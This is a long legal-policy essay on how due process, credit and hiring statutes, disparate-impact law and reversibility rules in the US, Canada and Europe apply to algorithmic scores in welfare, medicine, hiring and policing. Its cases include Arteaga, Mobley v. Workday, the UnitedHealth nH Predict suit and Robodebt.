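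Which due process test applies depends on the stage of the case. Colorado required two people whose convictions had been overturned or vacated to prove their innocence in a separate lawsuit before they could recover the money they had paid because of those convictions. The state argued for the *Medina* standard, but in *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017) the Supreme Court applied *Mathews* because the prosecutions were over and the presumption of innocence had returned. All three *Mathews* factors weighed against Colorado. *Mathews* might also apply to a score that officials use outside a prosecution, for example to put someone on a watchlist, if its use deprives that person of liberty or property. For a stop or an arrest, courts instead apply the Fourth Amendment, which requires an officer to have sufficient grounds.

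### Facial recognition and the right to a defence

Defendants have other rights that welfare claimants lack. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), due process requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, including evidence that undermines a witness. Lawyers in New Jersey have used that duty to obtain information about police software.

In 2019 a man robbed a shop in New Jersey and hit an employee with a pistol. Detectives sent camera footage to the New York police, whose facial recognition unit named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The detectives put his photograph among five others, and two employees picked it out. Arteaga denied involvement and said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

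His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the edited images, and the full list of candidates. The state supplied two, and the trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the software had only produced a photograph and that the witnesses had made the identification.

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered the state to hand over the other eleven items, under a protective order if necessary. It reasoned that if the software's match was wrong, the witnesses were choosing from a set of photographs that did not include the robber. The defence could therefore use the information to challenge the identification, criticise the investigation or suggest another culprit. The judges did not exclude the witnesses' evidence.

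The state's position resembled the argument, which failed in Houston and in the European credit-score case, that a human took the decisive step. For the New Jersey judges, it was enough that the information was relevant to the defence, and they did not ask how far the software had determined the result. They relied on *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), which gives a defendant access to the "raw materials" of an effective defence. *Ake* had used the *Mathews* factors, but in *Medina* the Supreme Court doubted that they were essential to the result in *Ake*. Arteaga's right to the information therefore did not depend on applying the welfare test in the criminal courts.

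Trial courts began to treat the thirteen items as a checklist. In January 2025 the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) declined to hear the state's appeal in a murder case, saying only that *Arteaga* applied. An informant had identified a man on video by a nickname and an Instagram account, and the police ran the account's profile picture through facial recognition. One search listed the defendant, Tybear Miles, as the eighth of ten candidates. No witness had identified him as the gunman.

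On 24 June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), unanimously rejected the checklist but kept most of its contents. The state must disclose which facial recognition tools it used, with basic facts about their makers, versions, error rates and operators. It must also disclose how it used them, including the images and the results. The court thought a fair trial would require at least this information in most cases. If the state shows good cause for keeping source code or other trade secrets confidential, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for them. Miles's lawyer had told the court that he did not yet know whether the source code would help.

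This is more workable than the Wisconsin warnings, because the defence gets enough information to judge whether it needs more. But the court relied partly on New Jersey's own rules, which give defendants unusually broad access to the prosecution's files, so a court in another state could reasonably distinguish the case. These rights also begin only with a prosecution. If officers question someone because of a false match and then release them, that person has no trial at which to ask for the candidate list.

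### A Medicaid cut and a bail score, factor by factor

Suppose a state cuts a disabled woman's care budget based on the output of a program like Idaho's, and a judge keeps an arrested man in jail before trial largely because software rated his risk of reoffending at eight out of ten.

The private interest is strong in both cases, but the man's is stronger. Without enough help, the woman may have to move from her home to an institution. The man loses his liberty at once, and perhaps his job, before any conviction.

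The risk of error is harder to establish for him than for the woman. She can produce a doctor's report that shows what care she needs, and Idaho's manual reviews showed how often a second look changed a budget. The man can prove that the file contains someone else's conviction, but he can hardly prove that the prediction was wrong, because in jail he has little chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. The error rate has to be estimated from people whom judges released. If 30 of every 100 released people with a score of eight were rearrested, a judge who hears only "eight out of ten" may think the chance of rearrest is 80 per cent. Telling both sides what the score means and showing the man which facts about him the program used would be valuable safeguards and would cost little.

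In the woman's case the government's interest is mainly financial, since safeguards for thousands of recipients can be expensive in total. In the man's case its interests are public safety and his appearance at trial, which weigh more. But the state already has to bring him before a judge, so disclosing the inputs and what the score means would add little cost. Explaining the whole model could take too long at a first hearing, and a court might reasonably leave that to a later one.

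By this reasoning, *Mathews* would give the man at least the disclosure that the woman gets, with a shorter first hearing. But a court might not apply *Mathews*, because a bail hearing is part of a criminal case and the state would argue that *Medina* governs. His lawyer could reply that he is still presumed innocent, as the claimants in *Nelson* were. *Nelson* may not help him, though, because their prosecutions had ended and his has just begun.

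## Do American rules on reasons and bias, written for credit and hiring, work in medicine and policing?

Americans turned down by a private bank or employer because of a risk score have to rely on statutes, most of which cover a single field. Two rules from these statutes have served as models elsewhere. One requires lenders to explain a refusal. The other requires employers to justify a selection method that excludes one race or sex much more than another, even if they did not intend to discriminate.

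### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not accept "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

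A lender with a simple points system can find the reasons for a refusal by arithmetic. Suppose that, compared with a typical successful applicant, a refused applicant lost 40 points for nearly exhausted credit cards, 30 for a late payment and 15 for a short credit history. The refusal letter lists those reasons in that order. In a machine-learning model, the effect of a late payment may depend on her income and dozens of other inputs. How much each factor lowered her score then depends on how the lender calculates it and whom it compares her with, so two sound methods can produce different letters about the same refusal.

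The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, barred lenders in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) from using a model to refuse credit if they could not give specific and accurate reasons for the refusals. Another circular, in 2024, applied the credit-reporting statute to scores that employers buy to assess workers.

The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* counts 67 withdrawn documents and notes that the bureau was following a new policy of avoiding guidance and did not dispute their content. The duty to give reasons remains in the Act and in Regulation B. A lender can now argue, without contradicting its regulator, that a complex model excuses a vague letter, but the wording of Regulation B gives that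 argument little support.

### The suit against Eightfold

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that gather or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. People can see their files and dispute errors in them. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give that person a copy of it.

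In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on that 1970 act and two California laws. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that the software labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications, and that Eightfold did not make the required disclosures or obtain consent. Their central claim, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), is that the "Match Score" Eightfold gives each candidate is a consumer report, the legal term for what a credit bureau sells.

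The statute appeals to applicants because they only have to prove that the score is a consumer report and that Eightfold skipped the required steps. They do not have to prove bias or an error in the score.

Eightfold denies that it is a bureau. It asked the federal court that now has the case to dismiss it, arguing that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) agrees that software makers are tool builders and thinks legislators should settle the matter.

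Eightfold's comparison with an ordinary tool is fair if the software only analyses what an applicant submitted. If it adds information from elsewhere and scores the combination, it does much the same thing as a credit bureau.

Even if the applicants won, patients and suspects would not gain a right to reasons, because the statute's definition of an adverse action does not cover a nurse's decision not to visit or an officer's decision to stop someone. It covers refusals of credit, insurance, jobs, licences and benefits, and decisions on transactions that a person started.

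A legislature could extend the definition, but the letter would be more useful in policing than in medicine. A refused borrower can use the reasons to correct her file or pay off a card before she applies again. A patient whose deterioration score stayed low gains little from learning a week later that her pulse had looked normal. Her nurse needs the reasons while she can still disagree with the score. A man whom the police flagged because his file contains someone else's conviction is closer to the borrower, since he could have the error removed. But a duty to disclose and correct the data would help him more than a list of four reasons.

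### Insurers have to look at the patient

An American health insurance rule comes closer to what a patient needs. Private companies run Medicare Advantage plans, which the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people. Since 2024, these plans have had to base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on the patient's own medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other suitably qualified professional must review the case before the plan refuses care on medical grounds, and the refusal must state specific reasons.

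The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use a program to assist its decisions, but it cannot end a patient's care solely because the program predicted how long the patient would need it. If the software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, the plan still has to find out on day 17 whether she can walk safely, even if most earlier patients like her could. A lender has no such duty and may refuse someone simply because people with similar records often defaulted.

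A case against the insurer UnitedHealth is testing how well this protection works. Patients' families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. The families allege that the company let the program replace its doctors' judgement, and that more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. That figure is a poor measure of the program's error rate, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases are more likely to. UnitedHealth denies using the program to make coverage decisions.

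The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaces many claims under state law. The surviving claims concern a contract. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth wanted evidence-gathering limited at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the judge refused in September 2025.

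In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026; ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, attribute the order to a promise in the plan documents, which made the company's actual practice relevant.

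In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the families can represent a wider class. UnitedHealth then tried to add the defence that courts cannot revise prices approved by regulators. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the families objected that the defence came too late, because they had long said that members overpaid for their plans.

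Patients can appeal a refusal under Medicare's procedures, but their claim in this lawsuit rests on what the insurer promised. An insurer that removed the sentence about physicians from its documents might avoid a similar suit, though the Medicare rules would still bind it. The court will nevertheless have to examine how far doctors followed the number, a question that recurs in the European cases.

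The Fourth Amendment requires a police officer to have grounds that concern the person he stops, but Loomis's claim to an individualized sentence failed.

### Disparate impact from the power plant to the clinic

The rule on bias began with a case about manual jobs at Duke Power, a power company in North Carolina. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for better jobs. Both requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, prohibits such barriers even when the employer does not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

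Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991, in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

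The idea spread to lending, where Regulation B long recognised it, and to housing, where the Supreme Court accepted it in 2015. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act brought a version of it to medicine by forbidding discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the section to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper charts as well as AI. By May 2025 hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

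The focus on inputs suits some known problems. A common formula for kidney function used to include a correction for Black patients that made their kidneys look healthier, which could delay their place on a transplant list. But bias can also enter when race is not an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program ignored race and scored patients by their predicted health costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

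A tool whose only input was past spending would not trigger the duty to search for risky inputs. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but courts have disagreed on whether patients themselves can sue over a disparate impact by race.

### A police test and a police flag

The clearest limit on applying these rules to policing comes from a case about hiring. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had to pass a test of verbal ability, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. They sued under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because Title VII did not yet cover government employers when they filed. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect alone does not violate the Constitution, and that the applicants had to prove a discriminatory purpose.

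If a police force's hiring software disproportionately rejects Black applicants, they can sue under Title VII without proving intent, but Black residents whom the force's software disproportionately flags as suspects generally have to prove it, because no equivalent of Title VII governs whom the police suspect. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, as most police forces do, but in 2001 the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue under it over disparate impact alone. Evidence like that in the *Bridges* case, where a Welsh police force had never checked its face recognition software for bias, would therefore help a claimant much less in an American court.

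### The federal retreat

Federal agencies could once act on disparate impact where individuals could not sue, but since 2025 the government has been giving up that role. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools off its website. An executive order in April directed agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement, and in December the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on hiring software, that this did not change the law for private employers.

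The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went much further in June. The office, which gives the executive branch legal opinions, argued that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to uncover probable intent to discriminate. Under its reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer loses only if its practice is irrational or arbitrary.

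The concern about quotas is serious, and some Supreme Court justices have shared it. But the presumption fits the statute badly, because Congress expressly required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. The opinion does not bind courts, so an employer that relies on it can still lose to a private plaintiff.

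In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its advice on using arrest and conviction records in hiring, which had discouraged employers from treating police data as decisive. It sent the White House its plan to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The employment law firm Ogletree notes that rescinding the guidelines would remove employers' official method for validating a test but leave their liability in place.

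### What a ratio of 0.75 shows

The Uniform Guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, which many people outside employment law treat as the definition of disparate impact. Suppose an employer's software invites 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women to an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Because this is below four-fifths, or 80 per cent, federal agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact.

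The guidelines treat the number as a rough signal. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and 600 men and 450 women got interviews, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If only 20 of each applied and 12 men and 9 women got interviews, the gap could easily be due to chance. Even when the ratio is above 0.8, the gap can count against the employer if it is statistically and practically significant. When the ratio is low, the employer may still defend itself by proving that the software predicts good work.

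*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticises computer scientists for dropping these qualifications. Researchers on responsible AI turned one part of American employment law into a general "disparate impact metric", and developers built it into popular software for checking fairness. Officials had used the threshold to decide where to look for discrimination, but it became a standard that a system in any field could pass or fail. The paper calls this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts carry a concept into a field without the knowledge that gave it meaning.

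If a hospital's alert system flags 60 of 1,000 patients in group A and 45 of 1,000 in group B as likely to deteriorate, the ratio is again 0.75. But the ratio doesn't show whether the system treats group B badly, because that depends on how many patients in group B actually deteriorate.

| | Group A | Group B, if less ill | Group B, if equally ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 60 | 45 | 60 |
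| Alerts | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Correct alerts | 48 | 36 | 30 |
| Patients the system misses | 12 | 9 | 30 |
| Share of deteriorating patients it catches | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If group B is less ill, the system works equally well for both groups and the ratio is harmless. If the groups are equally ill, it misses 30 patients in group B and 12 in group A. A ratio of 1 would not be reassuring either. If group B had 100 deteriorating patients and also got 60 alerts, the system would miss at least 40 of them. Obermeyer and colleagues found bias by comparing how ill patients with the same score were. Comparing selection rates could not have shown it.

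In policing, it is unclear even which outcome counts as "selection" when calculating the ratio, because being flagged is a burden rather than a benefit. Suppose police use software to choose people on probation for home visits. In group A, 200 of 1,000 people will reoffend, and the software flags 240, 120 of them correctly. In group B, 100 of 1,000 will reoffend, and it flags 120, 60 of them correctly. If "selection" means being left alone, the rates are 76 and 88 per cent, and the ratio of 0.86 passes. If it means being flagged, the rates are 24 and 12 per cent, and the ratio of 0.5 fails.

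Measures of error also conflict. In both groups half the flags are right, and the software catches 60 per cent of reoffenders, so the police can say that a flag means the same for everyone. But it wrongly flags 120 of the 800 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 15 per cent, against 60 of 900 in group B, or under 7 per cent. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have equal rates of false alarms and missed cases. The law therefore has to choose which error matters more, and the four-fifths rule does not help with that choice.

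Hospitals are also more likely than police to learn the underlying rate. Patients who deteriorate usually end up in intensive care or on an operating table, although successful treatment hides some cases. Police records show whom officers caught, which depends partly on where they looked. If officers watched group A more closely, the figure of 200 reoffenders might reflect that surveillance rather than the group's behaviour.

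### When the vendor counts as the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed. Title VII and the statutes on age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates. The judge saw no difference between delegating that job to a person and delegating it to software. She dismissed the claim that Workday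 was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, and the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts that showed intent.

Judge Lin also explained which vendors are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet program takes no part in the decision, and neither does the email provider that delivers the rejections. The judge tested Workday's position with the example of a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers lack intent because they do not know, so if the vendor is not an agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

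Chang defends the ruling against the objection that an employer cannot control a program it cannot inspect. Chang argues that agency law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can reconfigure the software, override its results or end the contract. This is a weak standard, since almost any customer can cancel a contract. Chang's stronger argument is that Workday, unlike the maker of a spreadsheet, influences the decision. Europe's determining-role test similarly distinguishes scores by their influence on the decision.

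The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Workday later argued that job applicants could no longer bring such claims because the Supreme Court had ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The judge rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, because the precedent she had followed did not depend on deference. In June she also allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. These rulings let the claims go forward but do not find that Workday's tools discriminated.

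The argument in *Mobley* is also in tension with the one in the Eightfold suit. A worker relying on *Mobley* argues that the vendor acts as the employer's agent, while a worker relying on the credit-reporting statute argues that the vendor is a separate business supplying reports to the employer. If courts accept that hiring software is the employer's agent, vendors may argue that its scores never leave the employer's organisation.

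### Suppliers to hospitals and police forces

Judge Lin's reasoning about function applies quite well to a company that sells software to hospitals. Triage software that proposes a category for each patient does part of the work that hospitals traditionally do, while a screen that displays pulse and temperature is more like a spreadsheet. But the reasoning depends on a statutory definition that includes the word "agent", and Section 1557 has none. Section 1557 applies to health programmes that receive federal money, and a company that only sells software to a hospital usually does not count as a recipient. The hospital would be responsible for the bias, and the patient could sue the vendor only under general law such as negligence or product liability.

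California employment law might apply to some medical AI. The June ruling on Workday relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's employment law. U.S. Healthworks was a medical company that examined job applicants. A firm that supplied it with AI to score those examinations might face the same liability to applicants, but *Raines* would not help patients who came for treatment.

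Companies that supply police are harder to hold liable. People sue police forces over constitutional rights under a federal statute that covers anyone acting "under color of" state law. A private company qualifies only in limited circumstances, for example if it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to the state alone or acts jointly with officials. A company whose staff search a face database for detectives and send back names might qualify. A company that sells a program for officers to run themselves probably does not, even if the officers follow it every time. Influence on the decision, which counted heavily against Workday, is therefore not enough.

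Judge Lin's example about the colleges can be adapted to policing. Suppose a vendor knows that its software flags people because they live in Black neighbourhoods, but the police who buy it do not. The police lack the discriminatory purpose that *Washington v. Davis* requires. The vendor has the knowledge, and perhaps the purpose, but it may not be acting for the state. The word "agent" closed this gap in employment law, but in policing it would remain open unless Congress or a state legislature closed it.

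## Should the rules be stricter when a decision cannot be undone?

The rulings on credit, hiring and welfare mostly depend on who made a decision and how much a score influenced it. Legal rules can also depend on what happens after a mistake. A bank can correct a wrongful refusal by lending the money a week later, but nobody can give a wrongly jailed man his week back. Reversibility means how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo a wrong decision and its effects. Canada uses reversibility to decide when a human must make the final decision. European legislators, and courts in Europe and the United States, use it for other purposes.

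### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound most federal departments since 2020. It is an internal government policy, not a statute, and it does not cover most hospitals and city police forces because they are not federal bodies. The directive applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client", so a department cannot avoid it by leaving the final decision to an officer. That practice has caused much litigation over Article 22 of the GDPR.

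Before a system goes into use, the department fills in a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. The table shows the 2023 version's descriptions and requirements beside the current score bands.

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Score, as share of maximum | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software alone | None |
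| II | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software alone | None |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the four grades of reversibility and the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also proposed that people at Levels I and II take part in quality checks and be able to override the software.

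### One system through the questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 on mitigation measures such as consultation and audit trails, worth up to 77.

In November 2025 Canada's immigration department published its assessment of a system that helps to process foreign students' requests to extend their study permits. The system can confirm that a routine applicant is eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Officers handle every other file and make all final decisions. Immigration News Canada (2025) reported the scores in *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions*, and the level follows from them in three steps:

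1. The answers on risk add up to 58 points.
2. The answers on mitigation add up to 69 of 77 points, or 90 per cent. A department that reaches 80 per cent deducts 15 per cent from its risk score, which leaves 49.3 points.
3. That is 29 per cent of the maximum of 169, so the system is at Level II.

The deduction made no difference here, since 58 points would be 34 per cent and also Level II.

Reversibility made hardly any difference either. In an older version of the tool, the answer "reversible" added one point and "likely reversible" added two. If each further step adds one more, an irreversible decision adds four. Changing the student system's answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would raise its final score from 29 to 31 per cent. The department would have needed about 43 more risk points to reach Level III, and all 20 questions on impact together carry only 52. By contrast, drawing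 on several sources of data added four points in the older version.

The level is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can undo the decision, although the directive describes the levels partly by reversibility. A system with irreversible effects can score as Level II if its data are simple and its design is open, and then no human has to make the final decision. The Secretariat's description of the levels is now closer to how the score is calculated. An earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, while the current one also mentions context and the risk associated with the data.

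One argument for a combined score is that some irreversible decisions are trivial, and a department should not need cabinet approval for them. But the score could keep that advantage and still assign at least Level III to any decision with a grave and irreversible effect on a person, whatever the other answers were.

### European tests for devices and high-risk uses

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 has a similar floor. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, a middle risk class. If the decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, the software moves up to class IIb. If they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health, it goes in class III, the highest, whatever the answers on other points.

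The word "may" makes the rule hard to apply. A wrong reading of almost any hospital measurement can lead to a death, so taken literally, class III would cover most clinical software. The EU's device authorities avoid this in their guidance by considering how critical the patient's condition is and whether the software itself diagnoses or only informs staff. A ward alert that prompts a nurse to check a patient can then be placed in a lower class, even though patients it misses may die.

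A higher class also has a different effect from a higher Canadian level. An outside body examines the product more closely before it goes on sale, but the higher class does not require a doctor to make the final decision.

Under the AI Act, reversibility matters at an earlier stage, when the European Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider factors including the number of people a system could harm, their dependence on the result, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the same provision, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

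This prevents the Commission from dismissing a wrongful arrest as short-lived. But it is very broad, because the EU's fundamental rights include data protection and freedom from discrimination. If a biased score led a bank to refuse a loan, the refusal would not count as easily reversible even if the bank granted the loan the next day. The factor can therefore do little to distinguish lending from policing. Once a use is on the list, the Act does not test its reversibility again, although the oversight measures must suit the system's risks.

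### When an error is final

Courts have mostly used reversibility to decide when a safeguard must apply and how much proof a decision needs. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court let officials stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because a claimant who later won would get full back payment.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let a state require strong evidence before a decision that could not be undone. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. The majority reasoned that new evidence or medical progress might still make it possible to correct a wrong decision to continue treatment, whereas a wrong decision to withdraw it "is not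 susceptible of correction". Missouri could therefore place more of the risk of error on those who wanted to withdraw treatment.

Later that year, former colleagues of Cruzan came forward with memories of what she had said. A Missouri judge found this evidence sufficient, making the correction the majority had described. Cruzan died in December 1990 after doctors removed the tube.

Justice Brennan made the best objection to this reasoning in his dissent. He argued that keeping a patient alive against her wishes also does irreparable harm, because it prolongs a condition she would have rejected and distorts her family's memory of her. The majority's comparison works only if wrongly continuing treatment is less harmful than wrongly ending it.

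In medicine, leaving things as they are is often the dangerous course. Suppose a hospital's software rates a patient's risk of deterioration as low. A needless visit takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed visit can be fatal. *Cruzan* would then support a rule that treats the two outputs differently. The software could send a nurse without human approval, but a low score should not be enough to cancel a round. Canada's permit tool has the same one-sided design, since it can approve applications but not refuse them.

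The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with irreversible harm by requiring the state to wait. *Jabari v. Turkey* (2000) concerned an Iranian woman who feared death by stoning if Turkey deported her. Because the harm would be irreversible, the Court required an independent and rigorous examination of her claim and the possibility of suspending the deportation. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), which concerned an Eritrean asylum seeker at a Paris airport, it went further and held that an appeal must suspend removal automatically if there are substantial grounds to fear torture or ill-treatment.

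The Court applies this rule only to the gravest harms. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), the French authorities removed a Brazilian man from French Guiana, where his family lived, less than an hour after he had applied to a court. The judges held that claims about family life do not require automatic suspension of a removal. They still ruled against France because the removal happened so quickly that he had no effective remedy.

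None of these cases involved software, but the method transfers easily to some automated decisions. An agency whose program recommends ending a benefit can keep paying until a person has examined the case. The method is much harder to apply to a police stop, which is over before any appeal could begin, so a check is useful only if it comes before the stop. In hospital triage, suspending the decision leaves the patient waiting, which may be the harm she fears. Emergencies add a further difficulty because the check itself takes time.

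### Debts that governments repaid

Two government programmes are strong evidence against the assumption that credit and welfare decisions need less protection in advance because money is the easiest thing to give back.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It searched for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings by spreading their annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while she received benefits. Her income for the year was A$26,000, which the scheme averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight. She then seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would have received a demand for repayment. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, but the scheme left recipients to find old payslips and disprove the debt.

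The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. This was a nearly complete reversal on paper, but a Royal Commission that reported in 2023 heard from people who had suffered lasting illness and from families who linked relatives' suicides to the demands. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

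In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small paperwork mistakes. The government has since offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. That money can clear a debt, but it cannot restore a marriage or home lost because of it.

It is disputed whether the scandal caused authorities to take children from these families into care. Statistics Netherlands concluded in 2022 that the scandal had not made child protection measures more likely than in comparable families. The scandal clearly damaged the families' finances.

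The Dutch parents also had a right of appeal throughout. But for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the tax office's all-or-nothing approach. For most families, appealing did not help until long after they had run out of money. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a claimant could manage until the back payment arrived. That assumption fails most often for the poor, as the Court had recognised earlier when it required a hearing before New York cut off welfare payments.

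### What remains after an arrest

An arrest usually ends within days. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph with images of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 Detroit paid him US$300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a software match alone.

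Few people in his position can prove a software error so easily. Employers and landlords may find an arrest record years later, and a person who misses a week of work may lose their job. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compares defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases went, largely by chance, to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention before trial made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and it reduced formal employment years later.

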